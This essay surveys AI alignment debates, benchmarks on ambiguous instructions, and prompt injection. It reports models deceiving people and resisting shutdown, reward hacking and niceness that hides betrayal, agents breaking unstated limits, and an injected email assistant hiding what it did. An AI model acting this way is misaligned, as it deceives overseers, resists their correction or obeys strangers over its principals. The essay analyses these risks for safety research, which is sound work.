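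You could forbid explosions, but then she might fall out of a second-storey window and break her neck. You would also rather she weren't burned or traumatised, and you would accept the family dog's death but not a neighbour's. Nobody can list every such preference in advance, and Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." The Outcome Pump has the same defect as the storage agent whose engineer set utility equal to dollars saved.

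People have often read this as a prediction that AI wouldn't understand what we want. Yudkowsky rejects that reading in a note added in May 2024. He says the story is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning that even their shortest complete description would be long. That complexity affects how much you would have to get a superintelligence to want. He says he never doubted that a superintelligence could predict or understand human values.

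Rob Bensinger made the distinction explicit in his 2013 essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Like Yudkowsky, he is associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Bensinger asks why you couldn't just tell a young AI to adopt better values once it was clever enough to understand them. He answers that somebody would have to write that sentence into the AI as code, and nothing in the machine already knows what the sentence means. The AI would keep acting on goals written by programmers with an imperfect grasp of human values, long after it understood those values better than the programmers did.

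So Bensinger accepts that the machine knows what its programmers meant, but denies that this knowledge would change its motivation. His machine is in one sense very obedient, since it pursues exactly the goal in its code, even if the programmers intended something else.

The administrator can now type the sentence, and a language model can already interpret it fairly well. How the model acts on it still depends on its training.

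Barnett argues that even this half should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic than they were. He points to the problem of specifying a function that rates how good any outcome is, which they called the value identification problem and expected to be hard. For example, in a 2017 talk, MIRI researcher Nate Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic", and that the first difficulty was the broom's objective, which left out other things Mickey cared about.

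Barnett thinks GPT-4 is well on the way to solving that problem to a human standard. A system could know what people value but refuse to tell you, or lie about it. He claims that you can ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get a usable answer. In principle, you could then build that answer into another machine as its goal. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he accepts that getting a machine to care is a separate problem.

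MIRI's side usually replies that the hard part was always making an AI care about human values. Barnett quotes Soares as saying that of course an AI would be able to read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, "but the hard bit is in making it care". Barnett shows fairly convincingly that MIRI's side had expected both understanding and caring to be hard. They also hadn't expected machines to understand language so early. Bensinger has acknowledged this, and in 2010 Yudkowsky approvingly quoted the line that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

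GPT-4's judgement may still be unsafe to use as a goal for a much more powerful machine. Steven Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 2* that if you train a language model hard enough against a learned model of human approval, it produces worthless outputs that score highly, such as the word "bean" over and over. A judge can be about as good as a person on the cases people normally meet and still be wrong about the strange cases that a powerful search will find. This matters less for the storage agent, which only has to judge a few hundred files, most of them ordinary.

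In a later restatement, Barnett puts more weight on behaviour. He says that around 2015 many people expected an AI to follow its goal rigidly to an extreme nobody wanted, and that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. This is partly a claim about motivation, in the thin sense that the models act on what they understand. Seth Herd called the original post "important but not well executed", and Barnett agrees that its careless wording led readers to mistake his argument for a claim about understanding alone.

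A similar disagreement arose in a 2023 public debate on AI risk, where the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discussed an imaginary AI that is told to fix climate change and decides to eliminate humans because they cause the emissions. She called this the fallacy of dumb superintelligence, arguing that a machine can't be smarter than humans in every respect and still lack the common sense to know why we made the request. In *The partial fallacy of dumb superintelligence*, Herd considers this argument a crux of the disagreement about AI risk, because well-informed sceptics find it persuasive and most alignment researchers dismiss it.

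Mitchell's point is right as a claim about knowledge, and Yudkowsky would agree with it. But her conclusion also needs a claim about motivation, because the imaginary AI might know why we asked and eliminate us anyway. Herd's proposal combines the two views, holding that understanding doesn't make a system care but does give engineers concepts they can use when they try to make it care.

### From possible to likely

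The principle behind the genie argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, quoted in Quanta Magazine in 2022, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. MIRI's 2017 research agenda gives the example that people understand that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction, and this doesn't make them disapprove of contraception.

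This refutes the claim that a clever machine must want what we want. But if a system could in principle understand an instruction and not care about it, we still can't infer how often training will produce one. That depends on how the system acquired its concepts and motives, and language models acquire theirs differently from the people in MIRI's example.

Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, contrasts training a language model with natural selection, which could not make early humans aim to spread their genes because they had no concept of genes. A language model learns concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from an enormous amount of human writing before developers train it to be honest or helpful. It could still know what honesty is without being motivated by it, but Carlsmith thinks that already having the concept makes later training more likely to give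 the model motives based on it.

Human concepts seem to give a model better goals to learn in training, but they don't determine which goal it learns. If you reward a model for answering truthfully and it already has a concept of honesty, training can easily strengthen "be honest." But it can also easily strengthen "say what the person grading you will approve of," because people write about seeking approval too.

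### Characters learned from text

The persona selection view goes beyond shared concepts to explain why models behave well. Human writing contains many characters, including patient teachers, conscientious accountants and villains, and a base model can continue a text in the voice of any of them. On this view, further training mostly selects one of these characters, the helpful assistant, and makes the model play it consistently. If this is right, the storage agent leaves the audit files alone for roughly the same reason that a conscientious administrator in an office email would.

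A rough calculation by Byrnes supports the idea that later training mostly selects among things the model can already do. Suppose you ask for a difficult mathematical proof. A network with random weights might write a correct one with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰. He guesses that pre-training raises this to 0.1%, training on human feedback to 1%, and outcome-based reinforcement learning to 30%. He says these numbers are somewhat made up. Pre-training accounts for about 156 of the 164 doublings in probability, or 95%.

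However, a few doublings can matter a lot. In his example, the later stages together make a correct proof 300 times more likely, taking it from rare to nearly a third of attempts. They could do the same for a bad habit that appeared in one in a thousand outputs after pre-training. So even if almost all of a model's abilities come from human text, the small remainder may determine which of the characters in that text you get.

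This view fits much of what goes wrong with current models. Carlsmith notes that when they deceive people or resist being shut down, they mostly do so for reasons people can understand, such as finishing the task, being helpful, or playing a different but recognisable character. He hasn't seen especially worrying cases of a model going rogue in pursuit of something strange. This is some evidence that the models' goals are less alien than those a reward function might have produced. It is less reassuring about safety, because models can play characters from human writing, and many of those are unpleasant. Learning from people also doesn't guarantee that a model will generalise like them. Byrnes's examples are the tricks that get models to break their rules and the death threats made by Sydney, an early Microsoft chatbot.

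Pachocki objects that a character chosen this way may not survive further training. A model that generally thinks well-intentioned thoughts can learn motivated reasoning if it is trained long enough to achieve very hard objectives, reinterpreting those thoughts to justify whatever the objective requires. A storage agent trained hard to lower bills might still write that it must protect the company's records, and then conclude that a file nobody has opened for two years isn't really a record. Pachocki says that OpenAI "likely" saw an example in recent security incidents involving another company's model, but this is a hedged remark about a competitor and he gives no details, so it adds little to the argument.

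### Whether safe goals have to be human-like

Carlsmith wrote his essay partly in answer to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue there that training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour, and that in a powerful enough system these drives will lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith shares some of this worry. He thinks it quite plausible that we would find current models' motives very odd if we understood them, and he finds some of the reasoning models have written in tests creepy.

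But he complains that people treat the evidence unevenly. They count Sydney as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't count the long absence of similar cases as a sign that it may be easier than they feared. He is right that you have to learn from both. But how much you should learn from good behaviour depends on whether you would have seen bad behaviour. If an agent would delete audit files only when it thought nobody would check, you couldn't discover this by watching it when it expected a check.

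His main point is that safe motives don't need to be human-like. Software that classifies images makes mistakes that no person would, and carefully altered pictures can make it give wrong answers, yet it can be reliable enough for real use, even on pictures unlike those it was trained on. Its concept of a cat is probably quite strange, but that matters only if it gives wrong answers on the pictures it is actually used on.

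Whether the same tolerance applies to an agent depends on what you want from it. Yudkowsky calls a system a "sovereign AI" if you would trust it to shape the whole future without accepting correction. Carlsmith accepts that a sovereign AI with slightly wrong values could be disastrous, because extreme optimisation turns small errors into large ones. But he doesn't think we should build one. He wants AI that follows instructions safely, and the most important motive for that is refusing to do things like resist shutdown or seize power.

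A refusal of this kind applies to actions rather than to long-term results. For example, a storage agent might refuse to delete audit files under any circumstances. If it instead wanted as many audit files as possible to survive, it could lock the administrator out of the system in case she deleted one. The refusal still works if the agent's idea of an audit file is a little odd, as long as it covers every audit file in this company's account.

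Carlsmith recognises that this leaves some of the usual problems. An agent with a strong long-term aim may look for the closest alternative that it doesn't refuse to take. If it won't delete anything in the audit folder but is very keen to lower the bill, it might move the files to another folder and delete them there. An odd concept leaves more of these gaps and makes them harder for people to predict.

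His argument does succeed against the claim that strange motives guarantee disaster. It is much less reassuring about systems far more capable than people, and he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange drives to stop such systems from seeking power. He hopes that AI at an intermediate level will follow instructions about as reliably as current models do, and that people can use its help to find a better approach before they have to take that risk.

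### If imitation matters less

A language model's goals seem familiar because it was trained on human text, but Byrnes expects that this training won't keep shaping what models do. When a model observes during pre-training that the next letter is "a", it becomes more likely to write "a" itself. The training turns what the model observes directly into what it does, so the model doesn't need any wish to imitate.

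Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man queue for ice cream. You learn that joining the queue gets you ice cream, but this gives you no reason to join unless you already want some. Most people also feel some pull to fit in with others, which comes from their social instincts. A machine without these instincts that learned its motives from rewards alone could study human kindness in great detail and treat it only as a fact about how humans behave.

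Byrnes expects the most powerful future systems to use learning algorithms closer to the brain's and not to learn by imitating text. Their motives would come from a reward function written in code, and he thinks AI that follows the letter of its goals but not the intent would then be a serious problem again. Nobody has yet built this kind of AI, and someone who expects language models to keep improving may reasonably give his prediction little weight.

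According to Pachocki, developers already use AI to check a model's actions against a written specification or "constitution", and reward the model accordingly, so some of the reward is effectively in English rather than code. Byrnes doubts that this would work for the systems he has in mind. A judge that sees only behaviour can't distinguish an agent that avoids doing bad things from one that avoids getting caught, so it rewards both.

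He makes a related argument about current language models. He divides a model's behaviour after pre-training into three parts: niceness that would last, niceness that would give way to betrayal if the opportunity arose, and a large amount of incoherent or bad-tempered behaviour. Training on human feedback removes most of the third part. But the two kinds of niceness look the same to the people giving feedback, so both grow and the ratio between them stays the same. That ratio starts out favouring lasting niceness, because most niceness in human writing is sincere.

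Outcome-based reinforcement learning then rewards success however the model achieves it, and Byrnes thinks this makes the ratio worse. He calls his diagram oversimplified, and he bases it partly on theory and partly on reports from heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than earlier ones did. Some early training tasks also had bugs that let models succeed by cheating, and he expects developers to fix those. It is plausible that this kind of training makes the ratio worse, but only experiments on training can establish by how much.

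Pachocki, who works at OpenAI, gives a similar warning. Because machine intelligence comes from a process so different from the one behind human intelligence, he writes, we can't assume that it follows human principles by default or generalises from them as a person would. Rewarding a model for keeping to a written specification works very well in the average case, but it can fail in situations that the training didn't cover. Later optimisation can weaken the effects of training on well-chosen text. Developers use both methods, and OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how either will generalise.

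Pachocki concludes that being able to test whether alignment methods have worked is, for now, arguably even more important than the methods themselves. For the storage company, this means the agent's fluent explanation of why audit files matter is weak evidence of what it will do with them. The company would learn more by putting dummy audit files in a test account, giving the agent a good reason to delete them, and checking the next day whether it did.

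## Ambiguous and incomplete instructions

Even an agent that reliably acts on what its principal means can go wrong if the instruction leaves that meaning unclear, as instructions often do. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) points out that linguists regard leaving things unsaid as a common feature of human language. Asking users to write more carefully will therefore solve only part of the problem. An instruction can fall short in at least four ways, and a remedy for one may do little for another.

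A word may have two meanings. In the earlier example, "clear out the old backups", "old" could mean expired (reading A, delete the expired backups) or merely superseded by a newer copy (reading B, delete all but the newest).

An instruction can also be unambiguous but leave out a limit. The administrator's instruction doesn't mention the audit files at all, so it omits the requirement to keep them.

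Instructions may conflict. Suppose the administrator wants the bill 40% lower by Friday, the compliance officer wants every backup from the last two years kept, and no set of deletions achieves both. An agent can use role labels in its context to resolve a conflict between its maker and its user, but not this one, because the administrator and the compliance officer are both users.

Finally, the author of an instruction may not have foreseen the situation. In Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example, the mining submersible finds intelligent life on the seabed. Its instruction to extract minerals is clear and consistent, but was written without such a discovery in mind. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the agent could at least reason about the creatures, under a description such as "new lifeform", and that its written reasoning would probably stay readable. But the submersible is out of contact,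 so nobody would be reading that reasoning, and the agent couldn't ask anyone what to do.

### When an agent should ask

For most agents somebody is available, but asking has a cost. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, point out that a question interrupts a person and holds up the work until she replies, and that too many questions make her trust the agent less. They argue that an ideal agent asks when the expected value of the information exceeds these costs, but they leave combining the two to future work. A simple version of the rule is easy to write down if you assume that the answer settles the meaning:

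ask if minₐ Σᵣ P(r) · L(a, r) > c

Here *r* is a possible reading of the instruction, and P(r) is the probability the agent gives it based on the wording and context. L(a, r) is the loss from taking action *a* when the principal meant *r*, and *c* is the loss from asking a question. The sum gives the expected loss of each action, and "min" selects the smallest. The agent should ask if even the best action has an expected loss greater than *c*.

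In the storage example, suppose asking a question has a loss of 2 and a correct choice has a loss of 0. If the agent follows A when the administrator meant B, the company pays for some unnecessary backups until she notices, a loss of 5. If the agent follows B when she meant A, it destroys backups the company needed, a loss of 1,000.

| P(A) | P(B) | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | What to do |
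|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 780 | A, without asking |
| 0.27 | 0.73 | 3.65 | 270 | Ask |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 4.95 | 10 | Ask |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 4.995 | 1 | B, without asking |

The top row uses the probability from the earlier example, where the company had a retention schedule. The agent is only 78% sure, but it should go ahead because the likely reading also does little harm if it's wrong. At the company that had never set expiry dates, the probability of A was about 0.27, so the agent should ask.

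The agent should still ask when it is 99% confident in B. An agent that asked only when it was less than 90% sure would therefore get both cases wrong, bothering the administrator at 78% and deleting the backups at 99%. That rule accounts for how likely a mistake is but not for how bad it would be. If the administrator were unreachable, the agent should follow A even if it were 99% sure that she meant B, because the expected loss is 4.95 from following A and 10 from following B.

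With these numbers, the agent should ask whenever the probability of B is between 0.4 and 0.998. The upper limit is hard to apply because the agent must tell 99% from 99.9%, and a model's estimates may not be nearly that precise. For irreversible actions, it is probably safer to have the scaffold require confirmation every time than to rely on the model's confidence.

Replies don't always settle the matter, either. If a reply has probability *s* of settling it and otherwise leaves the agent no better informed, the agent should ask when *s* times the smallest expected loss exceeds *c*. At 99% confidence in B, the agent should ask if the reply has more than about a 40% chance of settling the matter. A reversible action with a small loss might be better than asking. If moving the disputed files to a cheaper archive led to a loss of only 1 under either reading, the agent could do that without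 asking.

As before, the sum leaves out any reading the agent hasn't thought of, so following the rule can lead the agent to go ahead when it shouldn't.

### Whether agents notice the gap

An agent can only apply a rule like this if it notices that something is unclear. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this with 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects. They had GPT-4o write a shorter version of each report that left out much of the detail. In one experiment, they gave each agent either the full report or the short one at random, and recorded whether it asked the user anything in its first three turns. An agent should ask about the short reports and not the full ones, so one that always asks, or never does, is right about half the time.

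They also varied how strongly the instructions encouraged questions. The table shows how often each model made the right choice.

| Model | "Ask if anything is unclear" | "Make sure you have everything first" | "Asking is critical to success" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
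| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The column headings paraphrase the instructions. Models with similar scores can behave very differently. Under the strongest encouragement, Llama asked questions about 94% of the short reports and 93% of the full ones, so whether it asked had almost nothing to do with whether information was missing. Qwen never asked any questions. DeepSeek asked fewer the more it was encouraged to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, but it failed to ask about 18% of the short reports, and about 44% when the instructions merely allowed questions. When the instructions didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any.

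These models are old, and the short reports left out more than real users usually do, which should have made the gaps easier to spot. More recent models differ just as widely. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes 100 sessions per model on incomplete office tasks in a simulated software company. The models had a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, the first question came on average 43% of the way through GPT-5.2's actions and halfway through Claude's. Asking that late may do no harm if the agent is drafting a report, but a storage agent that asks what "old" means halfway through deleting things may already have deleted some that the user wanted to keep.

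Pu and colleagues took complete tasks and either deleted a piece of information or replaced it with something vague, such as "the file" or "an appropriate color". The vague version could be harder, because agents often made a confident, wrong assumption about what it meant, while missing information was sometimes easier to notice. An administrator who writes "the usual retention rules apply" may therefore be worse off than one who doesn't mention retention, if the agent has never seen the rules and guesses.

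### What an answer is worth

Asking helps when agents are made to do it. In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave agents the short reports and required them to question a simulated user who had the full version. Agents fixed up to 74% more problems this way than from the short reports alone. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate on full reports, the smaller Claude models up to 80%, and Llama 54%. The simulated user was probably more cooperative than a real one, and some models may have remembered the missing details from training, which would make asking look less useful than it is.

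Pu and colleagues found large gains from letting later models ask the user for missing information. They started from tool-use tasks that three leading models could each complete in at least one of three attempts, so Claude Opus 4.5 began at 100% by construction. Removing one piece of information cut its success rate to 60.5%, and a tool for asking the user raised it to 73.7%. With two pieces removed, the rate was 38.7% without the tool and 80.6% with it. The tool raised GPT-5.2's rate from 44.7% to 68.4% with one piece missing, and from 40.3% to 77.4% with two.

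It seems odd that Opus, once it could ask questions, did better with two pieces missing than with one. Pu and colleagues suggest that the user has more to contribute when more is missing. A larger gap may also be easier to notice. Counting a task as solved if one attempt in three succeeds is generous, because a company can't retry a task after its agent has deleted its backups.

The content of the questions matters as well as their number. Qwen asked about six questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, but they obtained a similar amount of information. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find there, such as how the program should behave. DeepSeek often asked about implementation details that the user didn't know. Llama asked questions such as whether any workarounds existed, which yielded very little information. *Asking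 What Matters* (2026) bases a training method for software tasks on this idea. It measures which kinds of information affect success and which questions users can answer, and rewards models accordingly.

A good storage agent would look for the retention schedule on its own, then ask the administrator a question only she can answer, such as whether the company still needs the audit files.

### Limits that nobody mentions

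Pu and colleagues' test excludes incomplete instructions that still make sense as complete tasks. For example, removing the ages from "find me all users between the age of 18 and 34" leaves "find me all users", and an agent that carries this out has done what it was told. But an instruction with a missing limit often looks complete. A user who means "delete the old backups except the audit files" may write only "delete the old backups".

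Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, kept these cases in. They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting directory permissions or transcribing audio, and wrote each in seven versions. One version was complete, and in the other six the goal, the context or the limits on permitted actions were either ambiguous or missing. They ran five recent models in four scaffolds, three times each, for 20,160 runs. They judged every result against the full set of limits, including any that the agent had not been given.

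| Fault in the instruction | Finished the task | Stayed within the limits | Did both | Did both, with questions answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Agents nearly always kept to the limits when the instructions stated them. When the instructions left them out, agents finished just as many tasks but broke a limit in every run they finished. They also rarely asked for clarification. An agent soon finds that it can't proceed without a goal, but it can finish a task without being told the limits.

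The zero needs careful interpretation. Huang and colleagues gave the agents tools whose use would break the limits and removed the sentences forbidding it, so some agents presumably did things that a reasonable person would also have done. Other limits covered protected profiles and credentials, which a careful employee might avoid without being told. The overall figure doesn't separate these cases, so it is good evidence that agents don't look for unstated limits, but not that they lack common sense.

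The last column is an estimate because Huang and colleagues never answered the agents' questions. For each run in which the agent asked something, they replaced the result with the average for the same model, scaffold and task under complete instructions. This optimistically assumes that the answer would have supplied everything missing from the instructions. Even with this assumption, questions would have rescued about a quarter of the runs with a missing goal and only 3% of those with missing limits.

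How often agents asked depended heavily on the scaffold. Across the six faulty versions, agents in a scaffold called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. Nor did strength on complete instructions carry over. The two GPT-5.6 models did best when they had all the information and worst of the five, on average, when they didn't. (This comparison counts a run that stopped to ask as unfinished, so it partly penalises caution.)

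If agents keep to stated limits, the obvious answer is to state more of them. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) gives some support for this. Across updates to the GPT-4o and Llama 3 models, the models became more than 20% worse at meeting 5.9% of the requirements left out of the prompt, almost twice the rate for stated requirements. So a storage agent that has always spared the audit files without being told to might stop when its maker switches to a newer model, even if the instruction stays the same.

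But the same work found that models followed each stated requirement less accurately as the list of requirements grew, and that accuracy fell more in smaller models. A longer list also can't include a limit that nobody has thought of.

### Doing what the principal means, and checking

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024), Herd proposes an agent whose central goal is to "do what I mean and check". The agent follows instructions as the principal intended them and consults her before doing anything consequential.

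He takes a good employee as his model. When her boss asks her to prepare some reports for the first time, she repeats back which reports she will prepare, where she will get the figures and when she will finish. If she is told to increase sales of one product, she doesn't do it by taking sales from another, because her boss might not want that. Even if she is quite sure her boss deep down wants a vacation, she doesn't arrange a month's cover for him without asking.

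The vacation example shows how this proposal differs from attempts to teach an AI its principal's values. An agent that pursued what the boss really wanted would book the month off, whereas Herd's agent tries to do what the boss says and only needs to know what people usually mean by such words. Herd thinks this is easier than specifying human values and lets people correct the agent as it works.

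He estimated in 2024 that language models understood what people meant more than 90% of the time, and thought this might be adequate with enough questions and reviews. That depends on the stakes. A 10% chance of losing 1,000 is an expected loss of 100, so the checking would have to catch almost all the serious mistakes.

Checking a plan with the administrator can reveal missing limits that questions about the wording would miss. Suppose the storage agent shows her a list of 212 files it is about to delete. If "audit-2021-keep" is on the list, she can object even though the agent did not identify audit files as special. Because either of them can catch the problem, showing a plan is a better remedy for missing limits than training agents to ask more questions, at least where the administrator reads the list. She may well stop reading after fifty harmless lists. Herd would also have the agent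 predict the consequences of major requests before it acts. This could identify the few items that deserve her attention, but only if the predictions are accurate.

Checking is less useful when instructions conflict, and useless on the seabed. In a conflict, the agent still has to decide whom to check with, since the administrator will approve the deletions and the compliance officer will reject them.

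### Herd's own objections

Herd has since become less confident that this will be easy, though more confident that developers will try it. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he sets aside the difficulty of getting a neural network to pursue any goal reliably and lists four problems that would remain.

One problem is that an agent told to fetch coffee can't do so if somebody shuts it down or changes its goal. If a capable agent's top priority is to carry out its latest instruction, it has a reason to resist both. That would ruin one of the main attractions of instruction-following, which is supposed to make an agent easy to stop. Herd suggests making the agent care more about the next instruction than about the current one. But an agent that has been shut down can't follow the next instruction either, so he puts shutting down when told to first, staying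 open to new instructions second, and carrying out the current one third. He says this feels "uncomfortably like a clumsy hack", but notes that current models handle ranked goals fairly well.

This argument depends on the agent being willing to do anything to complete its task. An agent that simply refuses to resist shutdown, as Carlsmith proposes, wouldn't decide to disable its off switch so that it could fetch coffee. It is a separate question whether training can make a very capable agent refuse that firmly.

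The next problem Herd raises is how an agent should identify its principals, the people whose instructions count. The agent also needs to know how to recognise an impostor, what to do if its principal dies, and how to resolve a disagreement within a group. Herd has no good solutions, though he isn't sure how serious these difficulties are. He worries more about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, because training that emphasises obedience may also make a model more obedient to the wrong people.

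Herd also worries about what people will ask for. An obedient agent is only as safe as the person instructing it, who may be foolish or malicious. As more people acquire very powerful agents of this kind, the chance that someone uses one to do something terrible rises, and Herd suspects that whoever attacks first would have the advantage. He thinks government control is the only realistic way to limit the technology's spread. These risks have little to do with how well agents understand instructions, but they limit the benefit of that understanding.

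The last problem on Herd's list is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems as well as to follow instructions, and these aims can conflict. He expects this mixture to make it even harder to predict what a future agent would conclude about its own goals. This seems the most immediate of the four problems, since developers already train models this way.

Herd would still probably choose instruction-following over human values as the target for the first AGI. People could tell such an agent to be honest about its intentions, and use its help to work out how to give later systems good values. He thinks Max Harms's proposal is probably better. It would make corrigibility, meaning readiness to be corrected or shut down, the agent's only goal. That would avoid the coffee problem and the mixture of aims, but not the trouble over principals or the spread of powerful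 agents. Herd doubts that developers will adopt it, because they would have to change how they train their models.

### Writing the principles down

Developers also use standing documents that describe how a model should behave in any task, such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. These documents can fill gaps in a user's instructions. If a document includes a rule to avoid irreversible damage when in doubt, the administrator doesn't have to repeat it every time she asks for a smaller bill. The documents can also rank the people who give instructions, which settles some conflicts in advance.

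Pachocki's distinction between goal alignment and value alignment separates these two functions. He counts following a ranking of instructions as goal alignment, and acting sensibly when instructions conflict or don't cover the situation as value alignment. By this distinction, "do what I mean and check" is mostly a proposal about goal alignment. The compliance officer's dispute with the administrator may need value alignment if no ranking covers it, and the submersible case certainly does.

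Pachocki says goal alignment has been extremely relevant in practice, but he generally has value alignment in mind when he discusses the long-term importance of alignment research. He wants future AI to keep human values whether or not it believes people are supervising it. Herd would rather put off most work on value alignment until obedient systems can help with it.

A reader commenting on Herd's list of problems doubts that the problem of harmful requests can wait. He argues that as agents become more capable, people will find more ways of asking for things that harm others, and developers can't list them all. He doesn't think ranking instructions by who gave them will help much either, because the top-ranked person may be the one asking for something harmful. In his view, the model has to weigh the consequences for other people, which requires a working grasp of human values. Herd replied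 that he had also imagined agents thinking through possible harms, but had assumed that developers would put following instructions ahead of avoiding harm when the two conflicted. He accepted that developers might try a mixture of both.

The reader's argument is stronger when the people at risk aren't principals. If the storage company tells its agent to delete records that a former employee needs for a lawsuit, the company will simply confirm the instruction if the agent checks. An agent with some concern for the employee might refuse, or report the request to the firm that built the agent, an option both the reader and Herd would like agents to have.

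But a general document can't include facts about a particular company, such as which files an auditor will want to see, because the developer doesn't know them. An agent can learn from principles that records matter and that deletion is permanent, but the administrator still has to tell it which records the company needs. For ordinary office work, the two remedies complement each other fairly well, because the agent learns from the document when to be careful and from the check what only the principal knows.

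The submersible's agent has only the document to guide it. It would have to infer from some general principle about avoiding harm that it should stop mining, in a situation that neither its principals nor its trainers had imagined. Pachocki's warning about training a model against a written specification fully applies here.

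## Prompt injection: instructions from people with no authority

The administrator and the compliance officer wanted different things from the storage agent, but both had a right to instruct it. Most of what an agent reads comes from people without that right. The emails, web pages and files it opens sometimes contain commands, and when an agent treats one as an instruction to follow, security researchers call it prompt injection. The injection is direct if the person using the system types the text, and indirect if someone plants it in material the agent will read later. Indirect injection is usually the harder problem for agents, because the principal may never see the text.

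People already attempt prompt injection outside laboratories. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

### One sentence in one file

Suppose the backup folder includes documents that the company's customers uploaded, and one of them is a text file in which someone asks any AI system tidying the folder to keep everything there. This is about as harmless as an injection can be, since the worst result is that the bill stays high.

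The file's date doesn't show whether the company still needs it, so the model requests the file's contents. The scaffold adds them to the context, labelled as a tool result, so the model bases its next output on both the administrator's sentence and the note.

The agent might mention the note in its report and carry on deleting expired backups. Or it might leave the whole folder alone and tell the administrator that it found nothing there to delete. In that case her instruction is still in the context, word for word, but the agent is no longer following it.

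The agent can't avoid this by ignoring everything it reads. The name "audit-2021-keep" arrived in a tool result, and a good agent takes notice of it, as it would of a retention schedule saved as a file. The agent should treat such text as evidence of what the administrator wants, without letting whoever wrote it decide what the agent does. In the earlier calculation, a note can change the probability of a reading, but the agent should still be trying to recover the administrator's meaning.

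How much the note should change those probabilities depends on who wrote it. The administrator would probably want the agent to respect a note from the compliance officer, but she might not care whether it respected one from a customer. Anyone who can upload a file could have written the same words, so the agent has to infer the author from other clues, such as how the file got there.

### No boundary between instructions and data

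Older software had a problem that looks similar, and programmers mostly solved it. Many early websites pasted whatever a visitor typed into a form straight into a command in SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL could make the database run it. The solution was to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text, even if it contains SQL.

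In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that the comparison with SQL injection misleads people. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so engineers can keep the two separate. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. Developers can label parts of the context and train the model to give some labels more weight, but the labels are more input to the same network, and nothing guarantees how much weight they get. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

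David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has special privileges and gets tricked into using them for someone who doesn't. The storage agent can delete backups and the customer can't, but the customer can write something that the agent will read. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only reduce the chance of confusion and the damage it does. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, it may not be a good use for a language model.

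### What this does to the argument for goals in words

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count it as an advantage that people can read a language agent's goal in its memory and correct it. The correction works because text in the agent's context changes what the agent does, but text put there by someone with no authority over the agent can change its behavior in the same way.

The idealised agent with a utility function is safer in this one respect, because reading a file wouldn't change its utility function, which isn't made of text that the agent reads. A file full of lies could still mislead it about the consequences of its actions, and it might then do something very stupid. Stating goals in words makes it much easier to tell an agent what you want, but it also makes it easier for strangers to give the agent their own goals.

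Injection also makes the agent's own reports less useful for catching mistakes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The hijacked assistant marks an email about a critical deadline as read and gives the user an ordinary-looking summary of the rest. A full record of the agent's actions would show what happened, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that these records are too long and complex for most people to check.

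A model may fall for prompt injection even if it understands language well. You could test this by asking the storage agent who wrote the note and what the administrator wanted. If it names the administrator as the author, it has mistaken the source, and clearer labels might help. If it answers both questions correctly but obeys the note anyway, it has understood the note's source and the administrator's wishes but given authority to the wrong person.

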